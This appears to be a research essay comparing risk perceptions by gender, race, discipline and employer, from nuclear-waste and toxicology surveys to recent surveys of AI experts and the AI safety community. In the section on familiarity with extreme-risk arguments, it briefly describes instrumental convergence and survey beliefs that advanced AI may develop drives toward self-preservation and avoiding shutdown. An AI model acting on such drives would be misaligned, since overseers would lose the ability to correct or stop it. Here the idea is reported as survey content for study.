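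According to the theory of identity-protective cognition, people accept or dismiss claims about danger in ways that protect the standing of groups they identify with. Suppose a man believes in free markets and established authority, and owes much of his status to industry. If people come to believe that industry is dangerous, governments may restrict it and he may lose some of that status, so he has a motive to doubt evidence about pollution. A woman with the same worldview may owe her status to something else, and so have less motive to doubt it.

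*Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the study, covered environmental damage, guns and abortion. Gender and race affected risk ratings only in combination with particular worldviews. The researchers concluded that the white male effect comes from white men who are both hierarchical and individualistic.

This theory predicts that the same men should worry more than others about some dangers. *Checking in on the "white male effect" for risk perception*, from Kahan's research group at the Cultural Cognition Project, describes a survey of 800 Americans in which white men were less worried than others about climate change, but more worried that high business taxes would harm people's health, safety or prosperity. In both cases hierarchical and individualistic white men accounted for the difference. Who appears unworried therefore depends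 on which hazards researchers ask about. The same people could look relaxed or anxious in a survey about AI, depending on whether it asked mostly about discrimination or loss of control.

The two studies reached different results on gender. Satterfield and colleagues found that women still gave higher risk ratings than men after controlling for political orientation, education, income and religious observance. Kahan's group found almost no gender difference once they accounted for worldviews. This may be partly because a single liberal-to-conservative scale is a cruder measure than two worldview scales. The studies also covered different hazards. Climate change, guns and abortion divide Americans politically, so worldview is more likely to affect how people rate them than how they rate lead paint or radon in the home.

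Sorting people into white and non-white also hides differences that matter for AI, since many developers in the United States are Asian. Braman and colleagues mention a 2003 study by Palmer in which Taiwanese-American men, like white men, rated health and technology risks low. They add that Finucane's team found Asian men closer to white men on certain risks. In Satterfield's survey, Asian women rated only 5 of 19 hazards higher than Asian men did, while Black and Hispanic women rated 13 higher than the men in their groups did. But Satterfield and colleagues found no ethnic group that was consistently more or less worried than the others, so the evidence on Asian men is suggestive at best. Still, it makes it hard to treat "white male" as a description of what AI developers have in common.

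Local conditions seem to matter less than one might expect. "Cancer Alley" is a heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi in Louisiana where everyone can see the industry. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* reports that women there still saw environmental risks as more serious than men did, and Black residents saw them as more serious than white residents did. White men who readily accepted risks again accounted for much of the difference.

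### Scientists and nuclear waste

Surveys of the public include too few scientists to separate the effect of gender from that of scientific training. Surveys of scientists separate the two better. *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also wanted stricter environmental management and strongly opposed imposing risks on people without their consent.

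The last difference is about values. A biologist and an engineer could agree on the chance of a leak and still disagree about whether exposing a town to that chance is acceptable. Some of the gap between their ratings may reflect this disagreement, because "a lot of risk" can mean either a high probability or a risk that nobody should have to bear.

Within the same field, scientists at universities or in state and local government tended to see more nuclear risk than those at federal organisations, at private research laboratories or in business consulting. This resembles the role effect, but the scientists had chosen their employers, and someone who distrusts nuclear power is less likely to apply to a nuclear laboratory.

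*Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, 1997) found that the gender gap in risk perception persists among people with scientific training. Male scientists saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than female scientists did, and neither their level of training nor their attitudes to nature and technology explained the difference. Gender and field had separate, additive effects, so women in the life sciences would tend to give the highest risk ratings and men in the physical sciences the lowest, with the other two groups in between.

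Women who choose technical fields may therefore resemble their male colleagues less than the research on interests seemed to suggest. They may enjoy the same work and still judge its risks differently. If AI is like nuclear technology in this way, hiring more women from the usual degree courses would raise a laboratory's average risk ratings somewhat, and hiring from other disciplines would raise them further. Higher ratings would not, however, show whether either group had noticed any new risks.

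The scientists in the 1997 study belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and lived in Colorado or New Mexico. They seem to be the same 1,011 people as in the 1993 study, so the two results are not independent. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* describes what is evidently the same survey in more detail. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues wrote this 1991 report for Sandia National Laboratories, a federal contractor. They put the same questions to members of the public, state legislators, and members of business associations and the Sierra Club (an environmental group). The table gives the share of each group that saw "extreme" risk or "a lot of risk".

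| Group | Respondents | Transporting nuclear waste | Storing it permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club members | 947 | 71% | 69% |
| General public | 1,098 | 65% | 56% |
| Business association members | 821 | 37% | 35% |
| Scientists and engineers | 1,011 | 28% | 25% |
| State legislators | 98 | 27% | 27% |

Greater knowledge may partly explain why the scientists worried less, but something else must have kept the legislators' and business people's ratings low. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues gave everyone a short test on radiation, and the scientists scored highest. In every group except the legislators, people with better scores saw less risk, even after the researchers controlled for many other beliefs. But the legislators and business people scored well below the scientists and only slightly above the Sierra Club members, yet their risk ratings were much closer to the scientists'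 than to the Sierra Club members'.

Political ideology is one possible explanation for these differences. *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (Rothman and Lichter, 1987) had argued that leadership groups' worries about new technologies partly express a deeper criticism of American society. In the 1991 report, conservative legislators saw less risk than liberal ones, but political ideology made no detectable difference among scientists once the researchers controlled for other beliefs. The scientists who saw the least risk tended to be older, to trust spokespeople for nuclear power plants, and to think that existing technology could make the waste acceptably safe.

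This is weaker evidence against ideology than it looks. One of the strongest predictors in the calculation was another belief, that the only solution was to stop producing nuclear waste. Someone who believes that already thinks the waste is dangerous, so the belief partly restates what the researchers were trying to explain. Ideology might also influence whom scientists trust, in which case controlling for trust would hide part of its effect.

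### Toxicologists and their employers

Comparing toxicologists, who study the harm that chemicals do, helps separate the influence of field from that of employer. They share a discipline, but some work for chemical companies and others for universities or governments. In Britain, toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in academic posts. An American survey also found differences between toxicologists in industry, universities and government.

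In *Intuitive toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995) repeated the American survey in Canada. The toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their employer, gender and worldview. This goes further than a finding about general attitudes, because their training should equip them to make technical judgments, such as whether a chemical that causes cancer in animals is likely to do so in people. Many of the toxicologists doubted that animal studies predicted human cancer well, whereas the public had great confidence in such studies when they found that a chemical caused cancer.

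If scientists share data and training but still disagree along these lines, the evidence must leave room for disagreement. Slovic concluded in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, a review of this research, that worldviews and values influence scientists as well as the public, particularly when scientists are working at the limits of their expertise. Extrapolating from rats to people is one such case, and forecasting what future AI systems will do is probably another.

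Managers may see less risk than the scientists they rely on. In *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998) surveyed 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company. Most of them judged the risks of most chemicals to be quite small, and their ratings were lower than those of British toxicologists. Feynman also reported lower risk estimates from managers at NASA. However, a survey of 19 people from one company is weak evidence on its own, and the managers may also have differed from the toxicologists in training, age and gender.

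### People who build a technology and people who study its effects

The closest precedent for the split between AI developers and people who study AI's harms comes from nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. For *New Risk or Old Risk, High Risk or No Risk?*, Maria Powell (2007) interviewed scientists who develop nanomaterials and scientists who study their effects on health and the environment. The developers tended to think the materials posed no new kinds of risk. The scientists who studied effects were more inclined to think they might, and stressed how little anyone knew.

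Either their jobs or their disciplines could explain why developers and people who study a material's effects judge its risks differently. Developers usually come from physics, chemistry or engineering, while people who study effects are often toxicologists or other life scientists. Barke and Jenkins-Smith's results suggest that risk judgments would differ between those fields even if everyone did the same job. In Powell's interviews, developers compared a new material with familiar ones that they already handled safely, while toxicologists drew on cases where very small particles had behaved differently in the body.

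Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer's *Science or Science Fiction?* (2012) analysed the views on climate change of 1,077 members of Alberta's professional association of engineers and geoscientists. Alberta's economy depends heavily on oil, so these professionals have a direct economic interest in the issue. The largest group, 36%, believed that climate change is happening, that people are the main cause and that governments should act. Most of the others doubted the human cause, the danger or the value of regulation to varying degrees. The doubters were more often older men in senior positions, and many worked in the oil and gas industry.

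Gender, age, rank and employer were correlated, so a survey can hardly determine which of them made someone a sceptic. The study does show that people with technical training still disagreed considerably. Its findings cannot be generalised to engineers elsewhere, because members of an association in an oil province are not typical of the profession.

### Experts compared with the public

In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Gene Rowe and George Wright (2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public or more accurately, although many people assume that experts worry less. The studies had often compared experts with laypeople who also differed from them in age, gender and education, and had sometimes counted people as experts on hazards outside their specialism.

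In the nuclear waste survey, some of the 37-point gap between scientists and the public on transporting waste could have come from the makeup of the two groups. Most scientists at the time were men, and men give lower risk ratings whether or not they are scientists, though gender alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The public also answered by telephone and the scientists by post, so the percentages do not isolate the effect of expertise.

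Scientists sometimes worry more than the public about a technology's risks. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Dietram Scheufele and colleagues (2007) compared 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers with 1,015 members of the public. The scientists were more optimistic about the benefits, but more of them were concerned about new health problems (over 30%, compared with about 20% of the public) and new forms of pollution (20%, compared with 15%). The public worried more about lost jobs, lost privacy and an arms race.

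Scientists worried more about the physical effects of nanotechnology, which their training covers, while the public worried more about social effects, which scientists' training usually does not cover. This fits neither the idea that experts are complacent nor the idea that they are cautious. It resembles what one would expect from Cech's idea of depoliticisation, in which engineers treat social questions as someone else's job. A simpler explanation is that members of the public had heard little about nanotechnology and fell back on existing worries about technology in general.

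### Which characteristics predict ratings best

Worldview is the best of the four predictors of how the public judges politically divisive hazards. It explains why some white men worry less about climate change but more about business taxes, a combination that neither gender nor a general tolerance of risk would explain. It is less clear whether worldview matters as much for hazards that are not politically divisive, or among specialists. Canadian toxicologists' judgments varied with worldview, but scientists' views on nuclear waste had no clear link with left-right politics.

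No single characteristic stands out as a predictor of specialists' risk judgments. Discipline and gender each predicted scientists' ratings of nuclear risk when the other was held constant, and ratings also differed by employer within disciplines. Employer made a difference among toxicologists too, so the nuclear result is unlikely to be a fluke. Employer is probably more useful than gender for predicting how a technical workforce rates the risks of its own product, because it also reflects what people are paid to do and whom they work with. This judgement is based on the consistency of the employer differences, not on a measured ranking. It is also unclear how much of the employer difference comes from people choosing employers who share their views.

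### When a low rating is correct

A low risk rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone missed the danger. Scientists who gave nuclear power a low rating had considered the danger and judged it to be small. On deaths alone, they were closer to the truth than many people who gave it a high rating. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* points out that nuclear power has directly caused far fewer deaths than coal power, which hardly anyone fears.

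Familiarity can also make experts complacent. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico named complacency among executives, engineers and government officials as a major cause. The engineers in Alberta who dismissed human-caused climate change had certainly heard of it but misjudged it, so a colleague could not have corrected them merely by mentioning it.

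Two groups can give different risk ratings and both be right if the harm falls mainly on one of them. In the 1994 survey, 45% of white respondents and about 65% of non-white respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived. Yet Flynn and colleagues asked people to rate the risk to the American public as a whole, and suspected that the gap in ratings would have been wider if non-white respondents had rated the risk to people like themselves. Someone who lives beside a chemical works and someone who lives far from one may each give a reasonable answer from what they know, and neither could learn much from a national average about the risk where the other lives.

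## What surveys of AI researchers show

Nuclear scientists' and toxicologists' ratings of risk varied with their gender and employer, and nuclear scientists' ratings also varied with their discipline. Surveys of AI researchers offer only a rough check on whether the same is true in AI, because most respondents work at universities, while companies build the most capable systems.

### How experts differ from the public

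The largest comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, between August and October, 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. The experts had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 and confirmed that their work related to AI. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years and 15% expected a negative one, compared with 17% and 35% of the public.

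The experts were not less worried about everything, though.

| Answer | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
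| Expect AI to harm elections | 61% | 50% |
| Expect AI to harm the news people get | 56% | 51% |
| Think it extremely or very likely that AI will cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

These answers fit neither version of the claim about developers very well. AI experts were as concerned about bias as the public was, though they should have been less concerned if they tended to overlook social harms. A smaller share of experts than of the public expected major harm to humans, which is the opposite of what we would expect if experts tended to overrate extreme risks. Neither result is decisive. "Major harm to humans" could mean many things short of an AI takeover, and the 21 conferences included several devoted to ethics and fairness, whose attendees probably worry about bias more than a typical developer does.

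Job losses are the clearest case of a social harm that worried experts less than the public, but experts had evidently thought about them. They were much more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% vs. 33%) and lawyers (38% vs. 23%). Fewer of them expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs (39% vs. 64%), and fewer still were very concerned. Job losses may have been a low priority for experts partly because they did not expect to suffer themselves, since 76% thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

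*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overall gap by a different method. In the study, 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public each rated 15 short scenarios, chosen at random from a set of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average rating was 19 for risk and 15 for benefit. The public's was 35 for risk and −5 for benefit.

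The experts also gave risk less weight than the public did. Brauner and colleagues calculated how strongly people's ratings of AI's risks and benefits predicted their overall judgment of it. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Two people who agreed about how risky AI is could therefore still disagree about whether it is good on balance, as the biologists and engineers may have done about nuclear waste.

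The results for single scenarios resemble Pew's. The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely. The experts thought it more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people, a typical social harm.

Brauner and colleagues asked respondents about risk to themselves and to society, but analysed only the answers about personal risk because the two were so closely related. A well-paid researcher who sees little personal risk in AI may be right. The experts were also more often men (about 78%, compared with just under half of the public) and younger (median age 36.5, compared with 51). The comparison does not adjust for gender or age, so either could explain part of the gap in risk ratings.

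In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked about values instead of risks. They surveyed 175 AI practitioners, a representative sample of 743 Americans, and 755 online crowdworkers. The practitioners considered values such as fairness and privacy less important than the representative sample did, and ranked them differently. Women and Black respondents considered these values more important than other respondents did. Liberal respondents were the most likely to prioritize fairness, more so than those who reported having experienced discrimination. This is some evidence that worldview matters in AI as well, and that experiencing a harm does not necessarily lead people to prioritize it.

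### Gender and employer

Pew's experts also disagreed with one another, most visibly by gender. The table compares men with women, and experts at universities with experts at private companies.

| Answer | Men | Women | University | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 63% | 36% | 55% | 63% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% | 45% | 54% |
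| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 81% | 64% | 75% | 80% |
| AI's designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well | 50% | 27% | 42% | 52% |

On each of these questions, the gap between men and women is more than twice the gap between universities and companies. This counts against the earlier conclusion that employer is probably a better guide than gender to how technical people judge their own product. Employer mattered much more when McClain and colleagues asked experts how confident they were that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of those at companies.

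The two kinds of employer are also not clearly separated in AI. Students made up 40% of the experts, and many will presumably go on to work for companies. Comparing people who build products with people who look for faults in them would test the role effect better, but Pew's categories do not allow this.

The gender gap was larger among experts than among the public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive effect. Among women in AI, 36% expected one, three times the share among women in general. That put them about midway between women in general and men in AI, which only partly supports the idea that women who choose AI resemble the men who choose it.

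Hiring more women would still leave experts far more optimistic about AI than the public. If half of Pew's experts had been women, and men and women had answered as they did, about 50% would have expected AI to have a positive effect instead of 56%. Only 17% of the public did. The effect of hiring more women would also depend on the risk. Female experts were far more concerned than male experts about bias, inaccurate information and the misuse of personal data, and somewhat more concerned about the loss of human connection (45%, compared with 35%). But they felt much the same as men about the use of AI to impersonate people and about job losses, which was the concern in the table on which experts and the public differed most.

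Some of the gender gap may reflect differences in what the men and women study. McClain and colleagues deliberately included conferences on ethics and fairness, as well as meetings of groups such as Women in Machine Learning. If the women in the sample were more likely than the men to study social harms, their research could explain part of their concern. The published results do not separate experts by subject.

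An older survey helps with this problem because everyone in it worked in the same field, natural language processing (NLP), which is the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers in May and June 2022. Each had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences in the previous three years. About two thirds were men, and 73% were academics.

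Michael and colleagues asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Overall, 36% agreed, but the share was higher among women (46%) and people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority in the field (53%). This pattern resembles the white male effect and is hard to reconcile with the idea that extreme risks mainly worry men who overrate intelligence. Michael and colleagues suggest that women and minorities may be more pessimistic because technology has already harmed them disproportionately, but did not test this.

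Gender gaps were larger on some ethical questions. Among women, 74% thought it unethical to build and release a system that people could easily misuse, compared with 53% of men. The carbon footprint of training large models was a major concern for 78% of women and 51% of men. These differences appeared months before ChatGPT's release, so the publicity that followed did not cause them.

A researcher's demographic group did little to predict their answers. The correlation between being a woman and worrying about the carbon footprint was only 0.20, because many women were unconcerned and many men were concerned. The strongest correlation between any group and any answer had a magnitude of 0.25 and involved employer, with 58% of industry researchers saying private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 82% of academics. Michael and colleagues conclude that opinions varied more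 within demographic groups than between them.

Respondents also guessed what their colleagues thought, and some guesses were far off. Only 25% agreed that better data and more accurate models could in principle solve the main ethical problems of current systems, but the average guess was 47%. And 82% thought the field should make more use of insights from related disciplines, but the average guess was 53%. If depoliticisation were as strong among these researchers as Cech suspects it is among engineers, more of them would presumably have treated ethics as a technical problem. The results also suggest that someone who notices a social harm may keep quiet because they wrongly believe their colleagues would think it irrelevant.

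### Whose views experts think AI reflects

McClain and colleagues also asked how well the people who design AI take the experiences and views of various groups into account. The table shows the share who answered "very well" or "somewhat well".

| Group | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 42% |
| Women | 44% | 27% |
| White adults | 73% | 40% |
| Asian adults | 50% | 25% |
| Black adults | 27% | 19% |
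| Hispanic adults | 25% | 17% |

The public's figures are lower partly because about four in ten people were unsure. Both groups think designers take more account of men than of women, and of white people than of anyone else. Half of the experts who responded were Asian, 32% were white, 5% were Hispanic and 2% were Black. If designers mainly served people like themselves, they should take at least as much account of Asian adults as of white adults. Experts evidently do not think designers work that way, although the sample is not an accurate count of who designs AI.

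One possible reason is the data. In a follow-up interview, one white expert said that biased models come mainly from text and images gathered from the internet, mostly from wealthy Western countries, and that developers do not understand their data sources well enough. On that account, a more varied team would help only if its members examined the data or had the authority to change it.

Female experts were more likely than male experts to think designers took good account of men (86%, compared with 73%), but less likely to think so of women, Black adults or Hispanic adults. Among female experts, 17% thought designers took good account of Black adults, compared with 30% of male experts. Personal experience alone does not explain why the women were more critical about Black and Hispanic adults, since most of the women did not belong to those groups.

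Among the experts, 52% overall and 48% of men said that designers did not take good account of Black or Hispanic people. Many people in the field therefore recognise the general problem. They may still miss particular harms, because someone can believe that designers neglect a group without knowing what the neglect consists of.

### Familiarity with the arguments about extreme risks

It is hard to weigh a risk well without knowing the arguments for it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI), Field (2025) tested whether experts know the main ideas behind worries about losing control of AI. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS conference papers, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or on AI safety.

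Many of the experts surveyed were unfamiliar with ideas from AI safety research. Instrumental convergence is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the term, and just 21% knew it fairly well or well. For scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at most heard the term. Even for the alignment problem, the general difficulty of making AI pursue what people want, 33% had at most heard the term.

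Respondents who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, although the correlation was weak (−0.23).

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about losing control of AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample, at most about ten people, knew the ideas well and were by far the most worried. Most had come through the same AI safety fellowship as Field. Including them strengthens the link between familiarity and concern in the sample, even if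 no such link exists among the other researchers.

In a small experiment within the survey, Field gave each respondent one of four passages at random. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing misuse of AI. Opinions hardly changed whichever passage people read. This is some evidence against the idea that hearing the arguments is enough to persuade sceptics. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people continued past this stage.

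Some respondents took the danger seriously without knowing the technical terms. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% thought that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. The second belief is close to instrumental convergence, so some people evidently held the idea without knowing its name. A survey that tests vocabulary will therefore overstate how unaware people are of the ideas.

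Roles may explain part of the pattern. Asked to rate the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Safety researchers are paid to study these risks, but they probably also chose the job because they were already worried. Each group had gaps in its knowledge. Safety researchers, for example, knew less about some standard machine-learning methods than the other experts did. Field did not compare men with women.

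### People who specialise in AI's risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers a different comparison because it covers people who specialise in the harms of AI. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see the whole group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. They came from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and 68% were men. They considered 24 risks from an existing classification.

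The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause various degrees of harm over the next five years. Catastrophes, as the researchers defined them, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and comparable damage to democracy or rights. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions.

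Specialists gave their highest average severity scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, to dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks (all 3.49), the concentration of power (3.47), and false information (3.44). These scores are too close to support a firm ranking. The concentration of power usually appears in lists of AI's social harms, and dangerous capabilities in lists of its extreme risks, yet the specialists rated them almost equally severe.

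When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (on 26.8% of the lists), the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The experts disagreed widely even though most were male and 79% came from Europe or North America, so sharing a gender and region evidently does not lead people to the same worries.

The severity scores depend on who answered. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the number of respondents ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject and that worried people may have been more likely to volunteer. Who answers could make a large difference to a risk's ranking, since overreliance on AI came eighth when everyone chose their top concerns but twentieth for severity. The experts had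 also seen one another's answers before the final round, so their agreement should not count as 272 independent judgements.

The panel considered developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the public the most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues argue that developers therefore have too little incentive to act, because caution costs them money while other people suffer most of the harm. If they are right, a harm could continue even after everyone at a company had noticed it, and changing who works there would do little to stop it.

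### What a list of risks cannot measure

All these surveys mainly asked people to react to statements or risks written by others, so they measure how much a risk concerns people, not whether they would have noticed it themselves. A harm that the survey writers overlooked cannot appear in the results. Michael and colleagues, who are NLP researchers themselves, brainstormed possible questions about their field and voted on which to include. If researchers in a field tend to overlook the same risk, a questionnaire they write will probably omit it. Brauner and colleagues reduced this problem somewhat by using expert workshops and checking that their scenarios covered areas of society such as law, religion and education.

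Experts may struggle to rate a risk even when a survey includes it. One of the 24 risks in the Delphi study concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale covered only harms to people, property, institutions and the environment. The experts did not know how to answer, and Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts. They also warn that the study probably undercounts harm to animals.

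The surveys also do little to explain the differences they find. To attribute a difference to gender, researchers would need to compare men and women in the same discipline, at the same career stage and with the same kind of employer, but these surveys mostly compare one characteristic at a time. In Pew's sample, for instance, the women may have been younger than the men or more likely to work at universities, and either could have affected the gender gap. The differences between university and company respondents were too small for employer alone to explain the large gender differences, but seniority and discipline remain possible explanations.

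Who chooses to respond may also skew the results. About 12% of the people on Pew's list completed the survey, about 10% of those whom Field contacted did so, and Michael and colleagues reached about 5% of the researchers who qualified. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to take part, but nobody knows whether this was truer of the worried or the enthusiastic. The answers can also become outdated quickly. Pew's date from 2024, and AI systems have become much more capable since, so both experts and the public may have changed their minds.

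Larger samples of company staff would help most. About 210 of Pew's experts were women, and about 210 worked for private companies. If the share of women was the same among company staff as in the whole sample, only about 45 respondents were women at companies. That is too few to tell whether these women agree more with their male colleagues or with women at universities.

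## Who works on AI safety and AI ethics, and what each group worries about

Most of the researchers in these surveys build AI or study how it works. Two smaller communities study what could go wrong. The AI safety community is concerned mainly with loss of control, catastrophic misuse and other extreme risks, while the AI ethics community is concerned mainly with discrimination, surveillance, labour and other social harms. Members of both look for harm as part of their work, so the pressure to ship a product does not easily explain why they focus on different harms, but differences in the makeup of the two communities might.

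### The safety community

For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) questioned about 125 people who work on the alignment problem. They ran the survey for AE Studio, a company that has its own alignment research programme. Nearly all respondents found the survey through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with the safety community, so people who avoid the forum are probably under-represented. But the sample included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and about 80% of respondents had funding for their work.

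Most of the respondents were under 30. Berg and colleagues report in one place that 84% were men and in another that men outnumbered women by about 9 to 1. Both figures could be right if roughly 7% of respondents identified as neither or did not answer. Either way, the group is more male than AI researchers and engineers in Europe, about a fifth of whom are women according to Interface. About 55% of respondents were at least somewhat progressive politically, and only four people called themselves conservative.

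The respondents also scored higher than the general population on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion). Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may be one reason people are drawn to AI safety. Spending the working day thinking about possible catastrophes could also make people more anxious. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

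One result is relevant to the claim that people who fear an AI takeover overrate intelligence. Respondents chose the quality that most makes a person effective, then guessed what the community would choose. They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much their colleagues valued hard work, collaboration and people skills. This counts against the idea that safety researchers think intelligence is all that matters in people, though they might still think it matters far more in a machine that can copy itself and never sleeps. The wrong guesses could also affect hiring, if people select for intelligence because they think everyone else would.

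Many safety researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Of the 2,078 people who answered the movement's 2024 survey, 69% were men, 26% were women and 75% were white. About 70% leaned left and fewer than 5% leaned right. Nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the whole movement, and less committed members probably take part less often.

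Effective altruists are mostly male and white, but the share of men is much higher among alignment researchers. Recruitment through the movement therefore cannot fully explain why so few women work on alignment. The technical training that most alignment jobs require is probably another cause.

### Background and choice of research

Within AI safety, men and women tend to prefer different research. MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, has data on 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 rounds who gave their gender. Interest was most skewed towards men in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what an AI model does by examining its internal workings, and most skewed towards women in governance. Women were also relatively more interested in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with people and each other.

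Berg and colleagues found a similar pattern. Women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of control rather than coexistence, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in computing, mathematics, physics or engineering. They were also more likely to want the field to draw on more disciplines. The sample can have included only about 12 to 20 women, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the preference for coexistence over control fits the MATS applicants' interest in cooperative AI.

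Field of study might explain much of this. Men make up about 80% of software engineering and physics, and women are the majority in the humanities. A physicist can move into interpretability more easily than a lawyer can, while legal training is an advantage in governance. If discipline is the cause, men and women with the same degree should prefer the same research, but the MATS figures do not separate applicants by degree.

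The difference also doesn't imply that men in the field want to keep other disciplines out. More than 55% of all the alignment researchers agreed that the field should be more multidisciplinary. They had underestimated their colleagues' support for this, as had the language researchers in the 2022 survey about their own field.

### Who worries and who works on the problem

The effective altruism surveys seem to contradict that survey of language researchers. Among about 3,000 effective altruists surveyed in 2022, men and white people were more likely than others to prioritize long-term causes, such as preventing an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic, over near-term ones such as global poverty. In the survey of language researchers that same year, women and members of under-represented minorities were more likely than others to think an AI catastrophe plausible. Neither the idea that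 extreme risks mainly worry white men nor the idea that they mainly worry people whom technology has harmed easily explains both results.

Recruitment might explain the contradiction. Global poverty was clearly effective altruism's top cause in 2015, and concern about AI grew later. Perhaps men tended to join through mathematics and computing, and women through an interest in global health. More committed members do care more about the long term. In 2024, highly engaged members wanted 39% of resources to go to long-term causes, while less engaged members wanted 30%.

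But gender and ethnicity still made a difference in the 2022 analysis, which controlled for engagement, age, year of joining and several other characteristics. Recruitment could matter in ways that these measures miss. The difference may also be fading. In 2024, when members divided resources between broad groups of causes, being a man made only a marginal difference to the share for long-term causes, and ethnicity made no substantial difference. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the 2022 analysis compared ratings for separate causes.

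The wording of the questions explains more, because effective altruists said which causes deserved resources, while language researchers said whether a catastrophe was plausible. Someone can think AI might kill millions of people and still want to spend the next pound on malaria nets. In 2022 the men's preference for long-term causes came at least partly from their lower ratings of near-term ones. Men were also more willing to back projects with a small chance of a huge effect, and more likely to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most. None of these attitudes requires a higher estimate of the danger from AI.

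The question the language researchers answered was also broader than the typical worry about losing control of AI. It concerned catastrophes caused by AI's decisions, so someone thinking of a faulty military system could agree. A researcher who had seen automated systems treat people badly might easily imagine such a catastrophe without ever having considered an AI takeover.

A third possibility is that people who worry about a risk often don't make a career of working on it. A career in alignment usually requires technical training, funding and a belief that the field will welcome you. Among effective altruists in 2024, men more often planned to have an impact through research, and women through building organisations, community building or communication. The field can therefore be overwhelmingly male even if women outside it worry about its subject at least as much as men do.

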